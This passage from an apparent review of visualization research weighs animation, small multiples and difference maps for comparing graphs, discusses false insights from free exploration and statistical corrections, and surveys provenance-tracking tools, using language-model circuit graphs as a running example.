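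The counter-argument is that novices also have the most to gain from seeing a process they cannot yet imagine. Berney and Bétrancourt describe this benefit but add that an easy animation can create an "illusion of understanding", in which people follow each step without working out how the steps are connected. Neither meta-analysis could test who benefits most, because too few experiments recorded what learners already knew. The claim that experts gain more from control is therefore a reasonable prediction from the theory, but only scattered evidence supports it.

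### From knots to networks

Animation and control help most with physical procedures such as tying knots, where people are learning the movement itself. The rotation experiments are about the shape of a solid object. A causal network has no moving parts and no hidden side, so these results are weak evidence about how to present one.

A few experiments used material closer to network diagrams. Morrison and Tversky taught people the permitted paths between members of a group or between objects. Diagrams worked better than text alone, though only for people with low spatial ability, and animating the path worked no better than showing a still diagram. Byrne, Catrambone and Stasko taught students computer algorithms, including depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph as far as it goes before backing up to try another. Watching an animation helped about as much as predicting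 the algorithm's next steps from still pictures.

The average of 0.01 for abstract diagrams also suggests that animation does little for networks. However, that category mixes networks with charts, maps and symbols, and it leaves out a relevant experiment. Blankenship and Dansereau found that animated node-link diagrams improved recall over still ones by 0.55 and 0.79 on two measures. Berney and Bétrancourt classed these diagrams as resembling their subject, although they define graphs and diagrams as abstract. If every comparison counted equally, moving the two recall comparisons into the abstract category would raise its average only to about 0.05. Adesope and Nesbit, who used concept maps with spoken commentary, found smaller gains of 0.17 to 0.34.

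Animation may therefore help people remember a node-link diagram that an author has prepared for teaching. None of these experiments tested whether animation helps them explain a graph of several hundred nodes.

In the Dallas graph, the order of the steps matters more than any movement between them, and arrows can show that order in a still picture. An animation could even mislead. If it lit up the route through Texas and then the direct route from Dallas, viewers might think that the model tries one after the other, when both contribute to the same answer. (Motion that helps people keep track of nodes when a layout changes has a different purpose.)

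Asking users to predict results is a more promising addition to a circuit-graph browser than animation. Before suppressing the Texas features, users could write down the answer they expect from the model, then compare it with the actual answer. Tversky and colleagues regard prediction as a proven aid to learning, and the browser would need only a text box to support it.

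## Animated transitions or side-by-side pictures for comparing graphs

Readers of a large graph often need to compare two states of it. They may want to see what a filter removed, how a network changed between two dates, or how a language model's route to "Sacramento" differs from its route to "Austin". To do this, they first have to match the nodes in one picture to those in the other.

Designers can help readers compare two graphs in three main ways. In an animated transition, nodes that belong to both graphs slide from their old positions to their new ones, while the others fade in or out. Small multiples are several pictures of the same kind set side by side. A difference map merges the two graphs into one drawing and uses colour to show which nodes and edges are only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both.

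### Moving countries

Robertson, Fernandez and colleagues (2008) compared animation with still pictures in *Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization*, using scatterplots instead of graphs. In the animation, each bubble stood for a country and moved as the years passed, showing 25 years of data in ten seconds. One still display drew every country's path in a single chart, and the other used small multiples, with a separate chart for each country.

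Eighteen people analysed the data by themselves and could replay the animation as often as they liked. Another 18 watched a presenter, who pointed out a related fact before each question and then ran the animation once more. Everyone answered 24 questions about 18 or 80 countries, such as which two had cut their energy consumption significantly.

| Average time per question | Animation | Small multiples | All paths in one chart |
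|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a presentation | 15.8 seconds | 25.3 seconds | 27.8 seconds |
| Analysing alone | 83.1 seconds | 45.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

Small multiples also led to more accurate answers than animation, although accuracy across all three displays averaged only 65 per cent. Animation's fast times in the presentation are little evidence in its favour, because the screen showed only the final year when it ended and people had to answer from memory or guess. People working alone spent much longer replaying the animation, but were not significantly more accurate than the audience.

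Participants still found animation the most enjoyable and exciting display, though they generally agreed that they had lost track of some points. One complained, "It's hard to check all the flying balls!" *A Comparative Evaluation of Animation and Small Multiples for Trend Visualization* (Brehmer, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a later experiment with 96 people on mobile phones, who were also faster with small multiples. They felt slightly less confident with small multiples than with animation, and the more accurate display varied by task.

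Each chart in these small multiples showed one country's entire path, so nobody had to find the same country in several pictures. Pictures of a changing graph usually lack this advantage because each shows only one moment. Griffin and colleagues also used one picture per moment in a study of maps that Robertson and colleagues cite, and people were faster and more accurate with animation than with the pictures.

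### Changing networks

Even so, Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud (2011), in *Animation, Small Multiples, and the Effect of Mental Map Preservation*, found that people answered faster with small multiples than with animation on all five graph tasks, which included judging whether a graph had grown and whether a node had gained links. People made more errors with small multiples on two tasks, both of which involved identifying nodes or edges that joined the graph at the same time. Haste does not seem to explain the errors, because faster answers were not less accurate. A more likely reason is that animation draws attention to items as they appear.

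The better choice also depends on how many points in time the reader is comparing. Lee, Archambault and Nacenta (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Interactive Visualization Techniques for Time Navigation of Dynamic Graphs*, describe an experiment by Saraiya and colleagues in which animation worked better for comparing two points in time, while displays that laid out time across the screen worked better for more than two. The case for small multiples is therefore weaker when a reader only wants to compare a graph before and after one change.

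Small multiples also lose much of their advantage when the relevant pictures don't fit on the screen together. Lee, Archambault and Nacenta gave 24 people a network of 776 Instagram users and 8,182 interactions over 30 days. Dividing it into six-hour periods produced 120 pictures, but even an 86-inch screen showed only four at a time. With another interface, people could choose any periods to view side by side.

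When people compared the network's structure at separate moments, they took 1.42 times as long with ordinary small multiples as with pictures they chose themselves, and their accuracy was five percentage points lower. Both gaps nearly doubled when the moments were far apart. When people followed changes through one continuous period, however, choosing pictures took 1.42 times as long as scrolling through the ready-made ones. A browser for comparing prompts should therefore let the user put any two graphs next to each other instead of fixing their order.

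### Following nodes and looking back

Animation spares people from matching nodes between pictures, provided they can follow the movement. In *Can Animation Support the Visualization of Dynamic Graphs?*, Archambault and Purchase (2016) review the psychology behind this, including an experiment by Pylyshyn and Storm. People saw a set of identical crosses, of which one to five flashed, and then all the crosses moved at random. After seven to fifteen seconds, people had to say whether a given cross had flashed. When they had five crosses to follow, they were right 86.5 per cent of the time.

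Later experiments found that people track objects better when the objects move together and worse when they move fast. Linked nodes in a graph often move together, which should help. But nodes can also pass over one another, which the crosses in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiment never did.

A viewer who watches the wrong nodes during an animation has to replay it and remember what happened the last time. Small multiples, which show the graphs side by side, stay on the screen, but each picture has less room. If one graph of 40 nodes fills a monitor of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, each node gets a square about 228 pixels wide. With two such graphs, the square shrinks to 161 pixels, which is still enough for a label. With 20 graphs, it shrinks to 51 pixels, enough for six or seven letters.

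Much of the evidence for animated transitions comes from comparing them with a sudden jump between views. In *Animated Transitions in Statistical Data Graphics* (2007), Heer and Robertson ran two controlled experiments on bar charts, pie charts and scatterplots and found that animation could significantly improve how well people perceived a change. Bederson and Boltman (1999) found that animated transitions could help people recall parts of a tree diagram. Archambault and Purchase also describe experiments by Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, in which animation helped people who were panning and zooming around a graph too large for the screen, and reduced their errors in finding routes on metro maps.

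These results are a good reason to avoid sudden jumps when a program zooms or rearranges a graph. They do not show that animation is better than two pictures side by side, because people in the jump condition also had to remember the earlier view.

Designers can also stage a transition by splitting it into steps. For example, a program might fade out the old nodes, then move the shared ones, and finally fade in the new ones. According to *CSE442 Animation*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, Heer and Robertson found that people preferred simple staging and benefited from it, but that simple transitions worked better than those that did only one thing at a time. Designers should therefore use few stages. A later experiment by Chevalier and colleagues found that staggering the movement of different items had little benefit and made performance worse on some tasks.

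### Keeping nodes in place

A program can avoid most of the movement by giving each shared node the same position in both pictures. Researchers call this drawing stability, or preserving the mental map. Surprisingly, several early experiments, including the one from 2011, found little or no benefit from it.

Archambault and Purchase (2013), in *Mental Map Preservation Helps User Orientation in Dynamic Graphs*, suspected that the tasks in earlier experiments had been too easy to reveal a benefit from preserving the mental map. In many experiments, participants were asked about only a few nodes, which stayed brightly coloured throughout, so they could find those nodes wherever they moved.

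They therefore designed harder tasks for 28 people, using online discussion networks of 46 to 85 nodes at six successive times. The program coloured certain nodes at the first time only, and people had to find those nodes in the last picture. The nodes were either one, three or five separate nodes or a path of three, five or seven. In half the trials the layout was stable, and in the other half the program laid out the network independently for each time. With the stable layout, people were faster and made fewer errors on both tasks. Using animation rather than small multiples made no significant difference.

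In 2016, the same researchers reanalyzed the unstable half of the data, measuring how far each wrong answer was from the right one instead of counting all errors equally. By this measure, people came closer with animation when finding one or three nodes or following a path of any length. With five separate nodes, there was no evidence that either display was better, which fits the limit on how many moving objects people can track.

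This is the best evidence for animating a graph when its layout changes a lot, but it comes from a reanalysis of data in which the first analysis had found no difference. Stability had a much larger effect, so a designer should try to keep the nodes still before deciding how to animate them.

Position matters most when it is the reader's main way of recognising a node. Archambault and Purchase, in *On the Application of Experimental Results in Dynamic Graph Drawing*, call stability "a form of spatial highlighting". Keeping nodes in place helps people return to a node or retrace a path. Someone who only wants to know whether the graph has grown doesn't need to recognise any particular node. Labels also identify nodes, but people have to find a label before they can read it. In an experiment by Purchase and colleagues on graphs drawn in layers, stability was important for questions that referred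 to nodes by name and less important for questions about edges.

The best position for a node in one graph may be a poor one in the other, so keeping the layout stable can produce longer edges, more crossings or overlapping nodes. Saffrey and Purchase found that a stable layout could make graphs harder to read, especially when many nodes overlapped.

### Colouring the differences

A difference map uses colour to show what changed between two graphs, so readers don't have to match the graphs themselves. To test difference maps, Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud (2011), in *Difference Map Readability for Dynamic Graphs*, added them to animations, slide shows and small multiples. With the maps, people made significantly fewer errors in judging how many edges a graph had gained or lost, and they preferred the maps on every question. The experiment therefore supports adding these colours to other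 displays as well as using a difference map by itself.

Zaman, Kalra and Stuerzlinger (2011), in *The Effect of Animation, Dual View, Difference Layers and Relative ReLayout*, studied a case much closer to comparing two circuit graphs. They used pairs of diagrams, from different years, of which university courses students had to take before others. Each diagram had about 27 named nodes and 24 edges. Their program could show two versions side by side, and could also draw each version's missing nodes in transparent grey behind the other.

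The first study had 16 participants, and shared nodes had matching positions. Plain side-by-side pictures did badly, and participants particularly liked the version with the grey layer. In the second study, which had usable data from 12 people, some nodes changed position. Animation and marking the differences both helped, and participants preferred having both.

A pilot test showed that people can easily miss a difference without such marks. One version dropped the course MAST 2090 and added MAST 1090 at the same level, with the same number of links, and people who didn't read the labels often mistook one for the other. Highlighting every change worked best in the pilot, but people could then finish the task by clicking whatever was highlighted, without understanding how the diagram had changed, so the researchers left that condition out of the main study.

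### Two circuit graphs with 25 nodes in common

Suppose a researcher prunes the graphs for the Dallas and Oakland prompts to 40 nodes each, and 25 nodes appear in both. Each graph then has 15 nodes that the other lacks, so together they contain 55 different nodes.

| Display | What is on the screen | What the reader has to remember or work out |
|---|---|---|
| Animated transition | 15 nodes fade out, 15 fade in, and up to 25 move | Which nodes have gone, and where the shared ones went |
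| Side by side | 80 boxes, with each shared node drawn twice | Which boxes match |
| Difference picture | 55 nodes in three colours | How each graph looks by itself |

A reader who can follow five nodes at a time needs at least five viewings of the animation to follow all 25 shared nodes. If the browser keeps the shared nodes still, the reader only has to notice the 30 that fade in or out, but 30 is still far more than anyone can hold in working memory. The 15 Dallas nodes are also no longer on the screen when the animation ends.

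Side-by-side pictures keep both graphs visible, but matching nodes is slow if the layout puts shared nodes in different positions. The reader has to check about 20 labels on average to find a shared node in the Oakland graph, and all 40 to be sure that a node is missing. Matching every Dallas node this way takes about 1,100 checks. If shared nodes have the same positions in both pictures, the reader can instead compare the 55 positions one by one. A browser can also highlight a selected node in both pictures, so the reader doesn't have to search for it.

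The difference picture merges the two graphs, so it requires no matching, but it is more crowded than either graph. If each graph has six edges per node, the separate 40-node pictures are below the 50 nodes at which Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants failed a path-finding task more than half the time, while the merged picture, with 55 nodes, is above it. Hiding one colour leaves a single graph of 40 nodes.

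Filtering is an easier case because it only removes nodes and edges. The browser can keep the original layout and fade whatever the filter removes, so a single picture shows how the filtered graph differs from the original.

When the graphs come from two prompts, the colours need more careful interpretation. A feature with almost the same influence in both graphs can fall just above the pruning threshold in one and just below it in the other, which will look like a difference in how the model works. The browser could avoid this by using a fourth colour for nodes that are missing only because of pruning.

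The program also matches features by identity, not role. Suppose the Dallas graph has six features for Texas and the Oakland graph has six for California. The difference picture marks all 12 as changes, although they do the same job. If the researcher first merges each set into a supernode labelled "state", the program can match the two supernodes, and the remaining 18 differences are easier to see. But the reader then depends on the researcher's judgement that the two groups play the same role.

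## Does free exploration produce insights, and are they true?

Colouring the differences between two graphs helps people who already know what they want to compare. Others open a large graph without a question, hoping to notice something worth pursuing. The case for letting people explore freely depends largely on what this second group finds. If they find little, or if most of what they find is wrong, they might be better off with a static figure prepared by an author.

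### Why timed tasks are not enough

Experimenters have mostly timed people on tasks that are easy to score. *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations* (Saraiya, North and Duca, 2005) argues that such tasks are often a poor match for real use. *The Value of Information Visualization* argues that someone with a precise question can often get the answer from a database or a search engine, and that visualization seems most useful when people don't yet know what to ask. An experimenter who supplies the question therefore removes the situation in which exploration is supposed to help.

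Timed tasks also penalize every detour. Suppose people find the Texas feature in three seconds with one browser and in ten with another, but users of the slower browser more often notice the edges that bypass Texas. A timed search for Texas would favour the faster browser and would not reveal that the slower one helps people notice those edges.

### Counting what people notice

In *Toward measuring visualization insight*, North (2006) argues that if the purpose of visualization is insight, an evaluation should measure how much insight people get. He describes insights as complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected and relevant, which are all hard to count. Saraiya, North and Duca had used a less demanding definition, "an individual observation about the data by the participant".

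In this method, participants explore without set tasks. They first list the questions they would like to answer, then say aloud what they notice as they explore, and stop when they expect to learn nothing more. The researchers film the session and score each observation afterwards.

| Characteristic | How the researchers score it |
|---|---|
| Time | Minutes of exploration before the person makes the observation |
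| Value | An expert gives 1 or 2 points for a trivial observation, 3 for one about a particular process, and 4 or 5 for one that supports, contradicts or creates a hypothesis |
| Correctness | Experts judge whether the person misread the display |
| Directed or unexpected | The researchers check whether it answers a question on the person's list |
| Breadth or depth | An expert judges whether it is a general impression or a focused detail |

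The definition makes insights countable, but it is broad. "Gene A is high in experiment B" counts as one insight, and so does an idea for a new experiment. The value score separates the two if the expert judges well. Smuc, Mayr and colleagues (2009), in *To score or not to score*, also point out that insight studies use different definitions and measures, so comparing counts across studies is risky.

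### Five programs for gene data

Saraiya and colleagues used this method to compare five programs for studying gene activity. The 30 participants had at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field and were new to the program they used. Each worked with one program and one of three datasets. The datasets covered 1,060 genes at five time points after an infection, 861 genes in cells infected with three strains of influenza, and 170 genes in 90 people, 48 of whom had lupus.

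Users of Spotfire, a commercial program with sliders that filter several linked pictures at once, reported the most insights, and their insights had the highest total value. Users of Clusterview, a much simpler program built around a coloured table, reached their first insight soonest. GeneSpring offered the most kinds of pictures, but its users took about twice as long as Clusterview's and spent much of that time learning the program. Two of its six users gave up after trying to learn it for 45 minutes.

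The best program also depended on the data. TimeSearcher's users had more than twice as many insights about the time series as about either of the other datasets. HCE, which puts similar genes next to each other, did best on the influenza data, where its users made five observations unrelated to their original questions. It did badly on the other two datasets because it also rearranged the columns by similarity, which broke up the order of the time points and mixed patients with healthy people. Users could have turned this off, but the tutorial hadn't covered it and none of them asked. The only incorrect insights in the experiment came from two HCE users, who may have misread the rearranged table or its colours.

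Surprisingly, biologists with more experience had no more insights than novices, and no better ones. Saraiya and colleagues think motivation mattered more, because people took less care with someone else's data than they would have with their own. This is an impression from the sessions, since the experiment did not vary motivation. Nearly all the insights were broad, so the researchers gave up comparing the programs on depth.

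Every 10 to 15 minutes, participants also estimated how much of the possible insight they had gained. Their final estimates roughly matched the value of their insights across the five programs, but there were exceptions. Novices gave higher estimates than others, and software developers gave lower ones. On the lupus data, Spotfire and Clusterview users gained about the same amount of insight, but Spotfire users felt they had learned much more.

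HCE's success with the influenza data rests on two people, because only two used each program with each dataset. Sessions typically lasted less than two hours, while biologists may spend months on one dataset. *An Insight-Based Longitudinal Study of Visual Analytics* (Saraiya, North and colleagues, 2006) therefore followed the analysis of a bioinformatics dataset for longer, starting from the raw data. This is closer to how researchers work, but a single analysis cannot show whether another program would have led to more insight. *Insight-Based Studies for Pathway and Microarray Visualization Tools* comes closer to large graphs by studying programs that combine gene data with node-link diagrams of molecular interactions.

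### Most of the insights were false

People find patterns quickly when they explore. In *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016), Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues gave people census data to explore. Within minutes, every participant had found several patterns, such as higher earnings among people with a PhD. Almost none used a statistical method to check whether a difference could be due to chance.

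With real data, researchers often can't tell which patterns are genuine, so *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used generated data with known true relationships. *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics* (Garg and Wang, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes the datasets and the task. A dataset about sleep had ten attributes, including stress and hours of sleep, and one about shopping had 12. Each contained half as many true relationships as attributes, so only five of the 45 possible pairs in the sleep data were related. Participants explored the data with linked charts and wrote down what they noticed, for example that people over 55 seemed to sleep less than younger people.

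Over 60 per cent of these insights were false. Most of the errors were claims of patterns that did not exist. Harshal Gajjar, reviewing the study in the same slides, notes that neither a background in statistics nor experience with charts was significantly correlated with accuracy, at least among novices.

Saraiya and colleagues, by contrast, found that only two of 30 participants reported incorrect insights. But their experts judged correctness by whether people had misread the display, while Zgraggen and colleagues checked whether the pattern existed in the process that generated the data. Someone can correctly observe that a gene is more active in 48 lupus patients than in 42 healthy people, yet the difference may not appear in the next 90 people. Similarly, a user of a circuit graph can correctly see that a Texas feature feeds "Austin" but wrongly conclude that the model always uses the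 state as an intermediate step.

### A hundred glances

The more things a person looks at, the more likely some are to look interesting by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. Suppose a user looks at 100 pairs of unrelated attributes, and each pair has a 5 per cent chance of showing a striking pattern. The user should expect to see five striking patterns, all of them meaningless. If the pairs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one passes 50 per cent after 14 pairs and reaches 99.4 per cent after 100.

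Most data also contain some real relationships. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, ten of the 100 pairs are related, and a related pair has an 80 per cent chance of standing out.

| | Number of pairs | Chance of standing out | Pairs expected to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Unrelated | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |

About 36 per cent of the findings are then false. If only two of the 100 pairs were related, the user would expect 1.6 true findings and 4.9 false ones, so 75 per cent would be false. The reliability of a striking pattern therefore depends on how rare real patterns are, which someone exploring an unfamiliar graph doesn't know.

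The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons, the probability of a pattern arising by chance must be below 0.0005 instead of 0.05. This makes even one false finding unlikely, but in a standard test it also cuts the chance of detecting each real relationship from 80 to about 25 per cent, so the user would find two or three of the ten real relationships.

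It is also hard to say what counts as a comparison. Zhao and colleagues imagine an analyst, Eve, who looks at salaries, gender, education and marital status in a census before formally testing a difference in age. By then, she has implicitly tested between one and four other hypotheses, because each chart influenced her choice of the next. If there are no real effects, five independent tests have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The researchers' program, AWARE, treats every filtered chart as a hypothesis unless the user says otherwise.

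Counting the charts a reader views would miss many of the comparisons they can make in a network. *Visual Data Exploration as a Statistical Testing Procedure* (Savvides, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes comparisons within one view from comparisons between views. A single picture of 40 nodes contains 780 pairs of nodes, and a reader can compare many of them without clicking.

### What checking removes

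Zgraggen and colleagues also examined what would happen if someone tested the participants' insights. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a pattern at least that strong if nothing real were there. Garg and Wang give the share of false findings among the insights that passed each kind of check, with the threshold set at 5 per cent:

| Check | False findings among those that passed |
|---|---|
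| Test each reported insight on the same data | 11% |
| Test on the same data and correct for every comparison the person made | 6% |
| Test each reported insight on new data | 4.6% |

The second check corrects for all the comparisons participants made, including those they didn't report. Participants reported between five and six insights each, but they also made about 22 comparisons that they never wrote down, probably because the results looked uninteresting. The researchers reconstructed these from recordings, eye movements and interviews. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 28 comparisons, the smallest passes if it is at most 0.05/28, or about 0.0018. The two smallest both pass if the second is at most twice that, the three smallest if the third is at most three times that, and so on. This is less strict than Bonferroni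 because it limits the proportion of false findings rather than the chance of having any.

Most of the improvement came from running any test at all, so people must have reported many differences too small to pass even an ordinary test. A browser that showed the uncertainty of each difference might therefore prevent many errors, even before any correction for the number of comparisons. The ordinary test still let through about twice as many false findings as its threshold would suggest, because people made many comparisons. *Odds and insights* (2024) argues that the true extent of the problem probably depends on how charts show uncertainty and on what people stand to gain or lose from their decisions. Volunteers exploring invented sleep data had little reason to be careful.

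These corrections do not apply directly to a circuit graph. A graph for one prompt is not a random sample, so its edges have no p-values. A user can still find a false story by coincidence, because the graph has so many features to choose from. If a graph has 500 features and one in 50 has a label that happens to fit the user's story, ten will fit.

### Does more exploration lead to better findings?

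Shneiderman recommended that displays respond within a tenth of a second. Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, tested the effect of adding half a second of delay. With the delay, people did less and covered less of the data. They also made observations, drew generalisations and formed hypotheses less often. People who began with the delay continued to do worse after the delay ended.

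Progressive visualization can avoid such delays by showing a rough picture from part of the data and refining it as the program processes the rest. Zgraggen (2018) tested this approach in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* and concluded it is a viable way to explore large datasets. But a faster program also lets people make more comparisons, so if the proportion of false insights stays the same, they will make more false discoveries as well as more true ones.

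Spending longer does not guarantee better findings either. In Saraiya and colleagues' experiment, GeneSpring's users spent the most time, but their insights were less valuable than those of Spotfire's users. With both programs, people still felt they were learning after they had stopped reporting anything new. The researchers suggest that seeing the same data in several pictures made people more confident that they hadn't missed much. The extra views could have helped people check their findings, or just made them more confident in a wrong idea.

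*A Case Study Using Visualization Interaction Logs and Insight Metrics to Understand How Analysts Arrive at Insights* (Guo et al., 2016) compared people's recorded actions with scores for their insights and found that some features of their behaviour correlated with those scores. This can help a designer decide which actions to make easier. It does not establish that more of those actions would produce more insights, because already having a good idea may change how someone explores.

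Battle and Heer (2019), in *Characterizing Exploratory Visual Analysis*, gave 27 users of the program Tableau both open-ended and focused tasks. Users were right over 80 per cent of the time on focused tasks with definite answers. Their sequences of actions had much the same structure in both kinds of task, so it may be hard to tell from a log whether someone is exploring or answering a question. Researchers need to know what people were trying to find out, as well as what they did, to judge whether exploration is productive.

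### Measuring wandering

Critics of free exploration worry that users wander. This worry is testable if wandering means taking actions that neither produce nor test a claim. An action produces a claim if the user states something new based on what it revealed. It tests a claim if the user already had the claim in mind and the result could have counted against it.

Suppose a user of a circuit-graph browser performs 60 actions in half an hour. Twelve test a claim, nine produce one, and three of these do both, so 18 are productive. The other 42, or 70 per cent, are wandering. Researchers could compare this percentage between two browsers, or between novices and experts.

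Clicks alone would not show whether someone had tested an idea. A person may look at a feature, silently rule out an idea and move on, which should count as a test. Zgraggen and colleagues had participants watch recordings of their sessions and explain what they had been thinking, and the same method would work here. People also need to wander a little to learn where things are before they can make claims about them, so it makes sense to leave out the first few minutes or report them separately.

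The measure of wandering should be reported with the proportion of claims that survive a check, because a low wandering figure would not show that the user's claims were true. A user who made a confident false claim after every glance would count as never wandering.

### Exploration as a source of hypotheses

A defender of exploration can reply that its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. On this view, even Zgraggen and colleagues' result makes exploration worthwhile when insights are easy to check. If a person reports five or six insights in a short session and 40 per cent are true, that person has made about two real discoveries that they might never have thought to look for.

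Findings from free exploration still need to be checked. *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018) cites the statistician John Tukey's warning that treating exploratory findings as confirmed is "destructively foolish". The forking paths are the many analyses a person could have carried out. Even someone who runs a single test can be misled, because with different data they would have noticed something else and tested that instead.

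A confirming test therefore has to use evidence that played no part in suggesting the claim. The analyst should first write down the claim and the result that would refute it, then collect new data. If they can't collect new data, they can set aside part of the data before exploring, although a smaller sample makes real patterns harder to detect. Failing that, they can reuse the same data and correct for every comparison they made, which requires a record of them all. This is one reason for a browser to save exploration histories.

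For a circuit graph, new evidence can come from other prompts and from steering, which changes the model. After exploring the Dallas graph, a researcher could predict that Gemma also identifies the state first for cities in other states, choose ten new states before generating any graphs, and decide in advance which changes in the answers would count as success. If a wrong hypothesis had a one-in-four chance of looking right on each prompt, independently of the others, one success would mean little, but eight or more out of ten would occur by chance only about once in 2,400 attempts. The researcher would also have to report the failures, because trying 40 states and publishing the best ten would be further exploration rather than a test of the prediction.

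## Can another person retrace an exploration?

To correct for every comparison made during an exploration, a researcher needs a record of those comparisons, and so does anyone checking the result. Often the only record is a screenshot of the last view. If a researcher reaches a finding after fifty filters and clicks but publishes only the final picture, readers can't see which nodes the filters removed or how many other views the researcher looked at first. The number of views matters because each one is another chance to see a striking pattern by accident.

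A video of the session would show more, but *From Visual Exploration to Storytelling and Back Again* (Gratzl, Lex and colleagues, 2016) points out that videos are hard to edit and that viewers can't stop at a step and try something else.

Two people can also reach the same picture in different ways. Heer, Mackinlay and colleagues (2008), in *Graphical Histories for Visualization*, note that different filters may select the same items. For example, a filter for people over 65 and a filter for retired people might select the same 40 people in a small survey. The two charts would look identical, but they support different claims, and the two filters might select different groups in next year's survey.

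### What a history has to contain

Researchers call the history of an analysis its provenance. Ragan, Endert and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*, reviewed 50 papers and found five kinds of information that people want to keep:

| Kind of provenance | What the record contains | Example from the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where the data came from and how they changed | The prompt, the model and the transcoder |
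| Visualization | The views the user passed through | The graph at a threshold of 0.8 with six nodes pinned |
| Interaction | The user's actions | Raising the threshold to 0.9 |
| Insight | What the user concluded | "The model goes through Texas" |
| Rationale | Why the user did or concluded something | "I raised the threshold to look for a direct route" |

A program can record the first three automatically. It can't observe insights or reasons, so users have to write them down or say them aloud.

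Ragan and colleagues also list six purposes for such records: remembering an analysis, repeating it, undoing mistakes, working with colleagues, presenting results, and studying how people analyse data. A record that serves one purpose may not serve another. A list of the user's actions is enough to undo a mistake, but a colleague who wants to repeat the analysis also needs the same data. In the history tool that Heer and colleagues built for Tableau, old views change when the database changes unless the user has saved a copy of the data, so someone who opens the history later may see different numbers than the analyst did.

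### Storing states or storing actions

A program can store each state, meaning all the settings that produce a view, or the actions that lead from one state to the next. Storing actions takes much less space, but the program then has to replay or reverse them in sequence to reach an earlier view, whereas it can open a stored state directly.

As a compromise, *Trrack*, by Cutler, Gadhave and Lex, stores a full state occasionally and, for every other step, only the differences from the last full state. Suppose a view has 100 settings, each of 50 clicks changes two settings that no earlier click has changed, and the program stores a new full state whenever more than 20 settings differ from the last full state.

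| What the program stores | Values stored | What it needs to open the last view |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | 5,100 | One state |
| The first state and every action | 200 | One state and 50 actions |
| Occasional full states and differences | 982 | One state and one set of differences |

Whether a tool stores states or actions also affects what users can do with a history. Users can delete a state without affecting the others, but deleting an action may break later ones, for example if it created a group that a later action labels. But users can apply stored actions to new data, such as by repeating the same filters on another graph.

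### Six steps and two branches

People seldom explore in a straight line. In this invented session, a researcher opens the Dallas graph (view A), follows one idea, returns to an earlier view and tries another:

| Step | Starting view | Action | New view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Pin "Austin" | B |
| 2 | B | Pin the Texas features | C |
| 3 | C | Group them as "Texas" | D |
| 4 | B | Raise the threshold to 0.9 | E |
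| 5 | E | Pin a feature that leads straight from Dallas to "Austin" | F |
| 6 | F | Label it "direct route" | G |

The history is a tree that splits at B, with one branch ending at D and the other at G. Many programs keep only a linear undo list. If the researcher presses "undo" twice after step 3 and then raises the threshold, such a program discards C and D. The remaining history is A, B, E, F, G, as if the researcher had looked for a direct route from the start and had never grouped the Texas features.

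### From VisTrails to Trrack

VisTrails, an open-source program from the University of Utah, keeps the whole tree. Its users build a picture from a chain of processing steps called a pipeline. In an example from *Provenance for visualizations* (Silva, Freire and Callahan, 2007), a pipeline reads a medical scan, finds all the points with a chosen value and draws them as a surface. The user tries four values between 50 and 70 and compares the pictures side by side, then builds a second pipeline that draws the scan as a semi-transparent volume, which shows the skin on top of the bones.

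VisTrails records every change to the pipeline. In its history tree, each node is a version of the pipeline, and each edge represents the changes between two versions. Users can return to an old version and change it without losing the later ones. They can also compare two versions, and the program colours the steps that appear in only one. To keep the tree readable, the program normally shows only the versions the user has tagged as important.

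Heer and colleagues' tool for Tableau shows the history as a strip of small pictures, each with a description of the action that produced it. Users can click a picture to return to that view, add notes, search for views by chart type, or export selected views as slides. The researchers worried that the strip would become too long, so they looked for steps the program could leave out.

Usage logs from 36 people recorded 20,192 actions. These people pressed "undo" 1,023 times but "redo" only 82 times, so they seldom returned to a step they had undone. The tool therefore treats "undo" as "delete". It also merges runs of similar actions, such as filters applied less than 30 seconds apart. These rules would have removed or merged 61.7 per cent of the steps in the logged histories.

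That makes the history easier for the analyst to use, but less useful to someone checking the analysis. An undone step is often a failed idea, and a checker needs to know how many ideas failed. In the six-step example, the tool would delete C and D if the researcher went back with the undo button. It would keep them if the researcher clicked the small picture of B, or had bookmarked or annotated D.

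Gratzl and colleagues' CLUE (Capture, Label, Understand, Explain) records the user's exploration as a tree of states, including dead ends, and lets the user turn that history into a presentation. In an authoring mode, the user picks the states that matter, puts them in order, and adds text and arrows. The result is a "Vistory", which plays like a slide show. Like any authored path through a figure, it leaves things out, but readers can stop at any slide, open the full history behind it and continue exploring from there.

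In one of the researchers' scenarios, a historian in Europe makes a Vistory about wealth and life expectancy in European countries. A colleague in America opens it, goes back to the step where the historian selected Europe, and selects Africa instead. The program puts her work on a new branch, and she can have the program repeat his later steps there.

Gratzl and colleagues also retraced a published analysis of cancer subtypes in CLUE, following the original figure captions and video step by step, and reproduced two of the supplementary figures. They did retrace an exploration, but the earlier paper was their own group's work, so an outsider might have found it harder. Their Vistory records the retracing rather than the original discovery. The video had shown only the final story, so any dead ends in the first analysis were already lost.

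Trrack, by Cutler and colleagues, is a library that developers can add to their web-based tools. Each recorded action adds a node to a branching history, and users can attach notes to any node. They can share only the current state by copying the page's address, or every recorded step by exporting the history. By default, Trrack keeps the history only in the computer's temporary memory, so developers have to arrange for permanent storage. Developers also decide which actions to record. If they leave out filtering, for instance, nobody can later count the filters a user tried.

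### Do histories help people?

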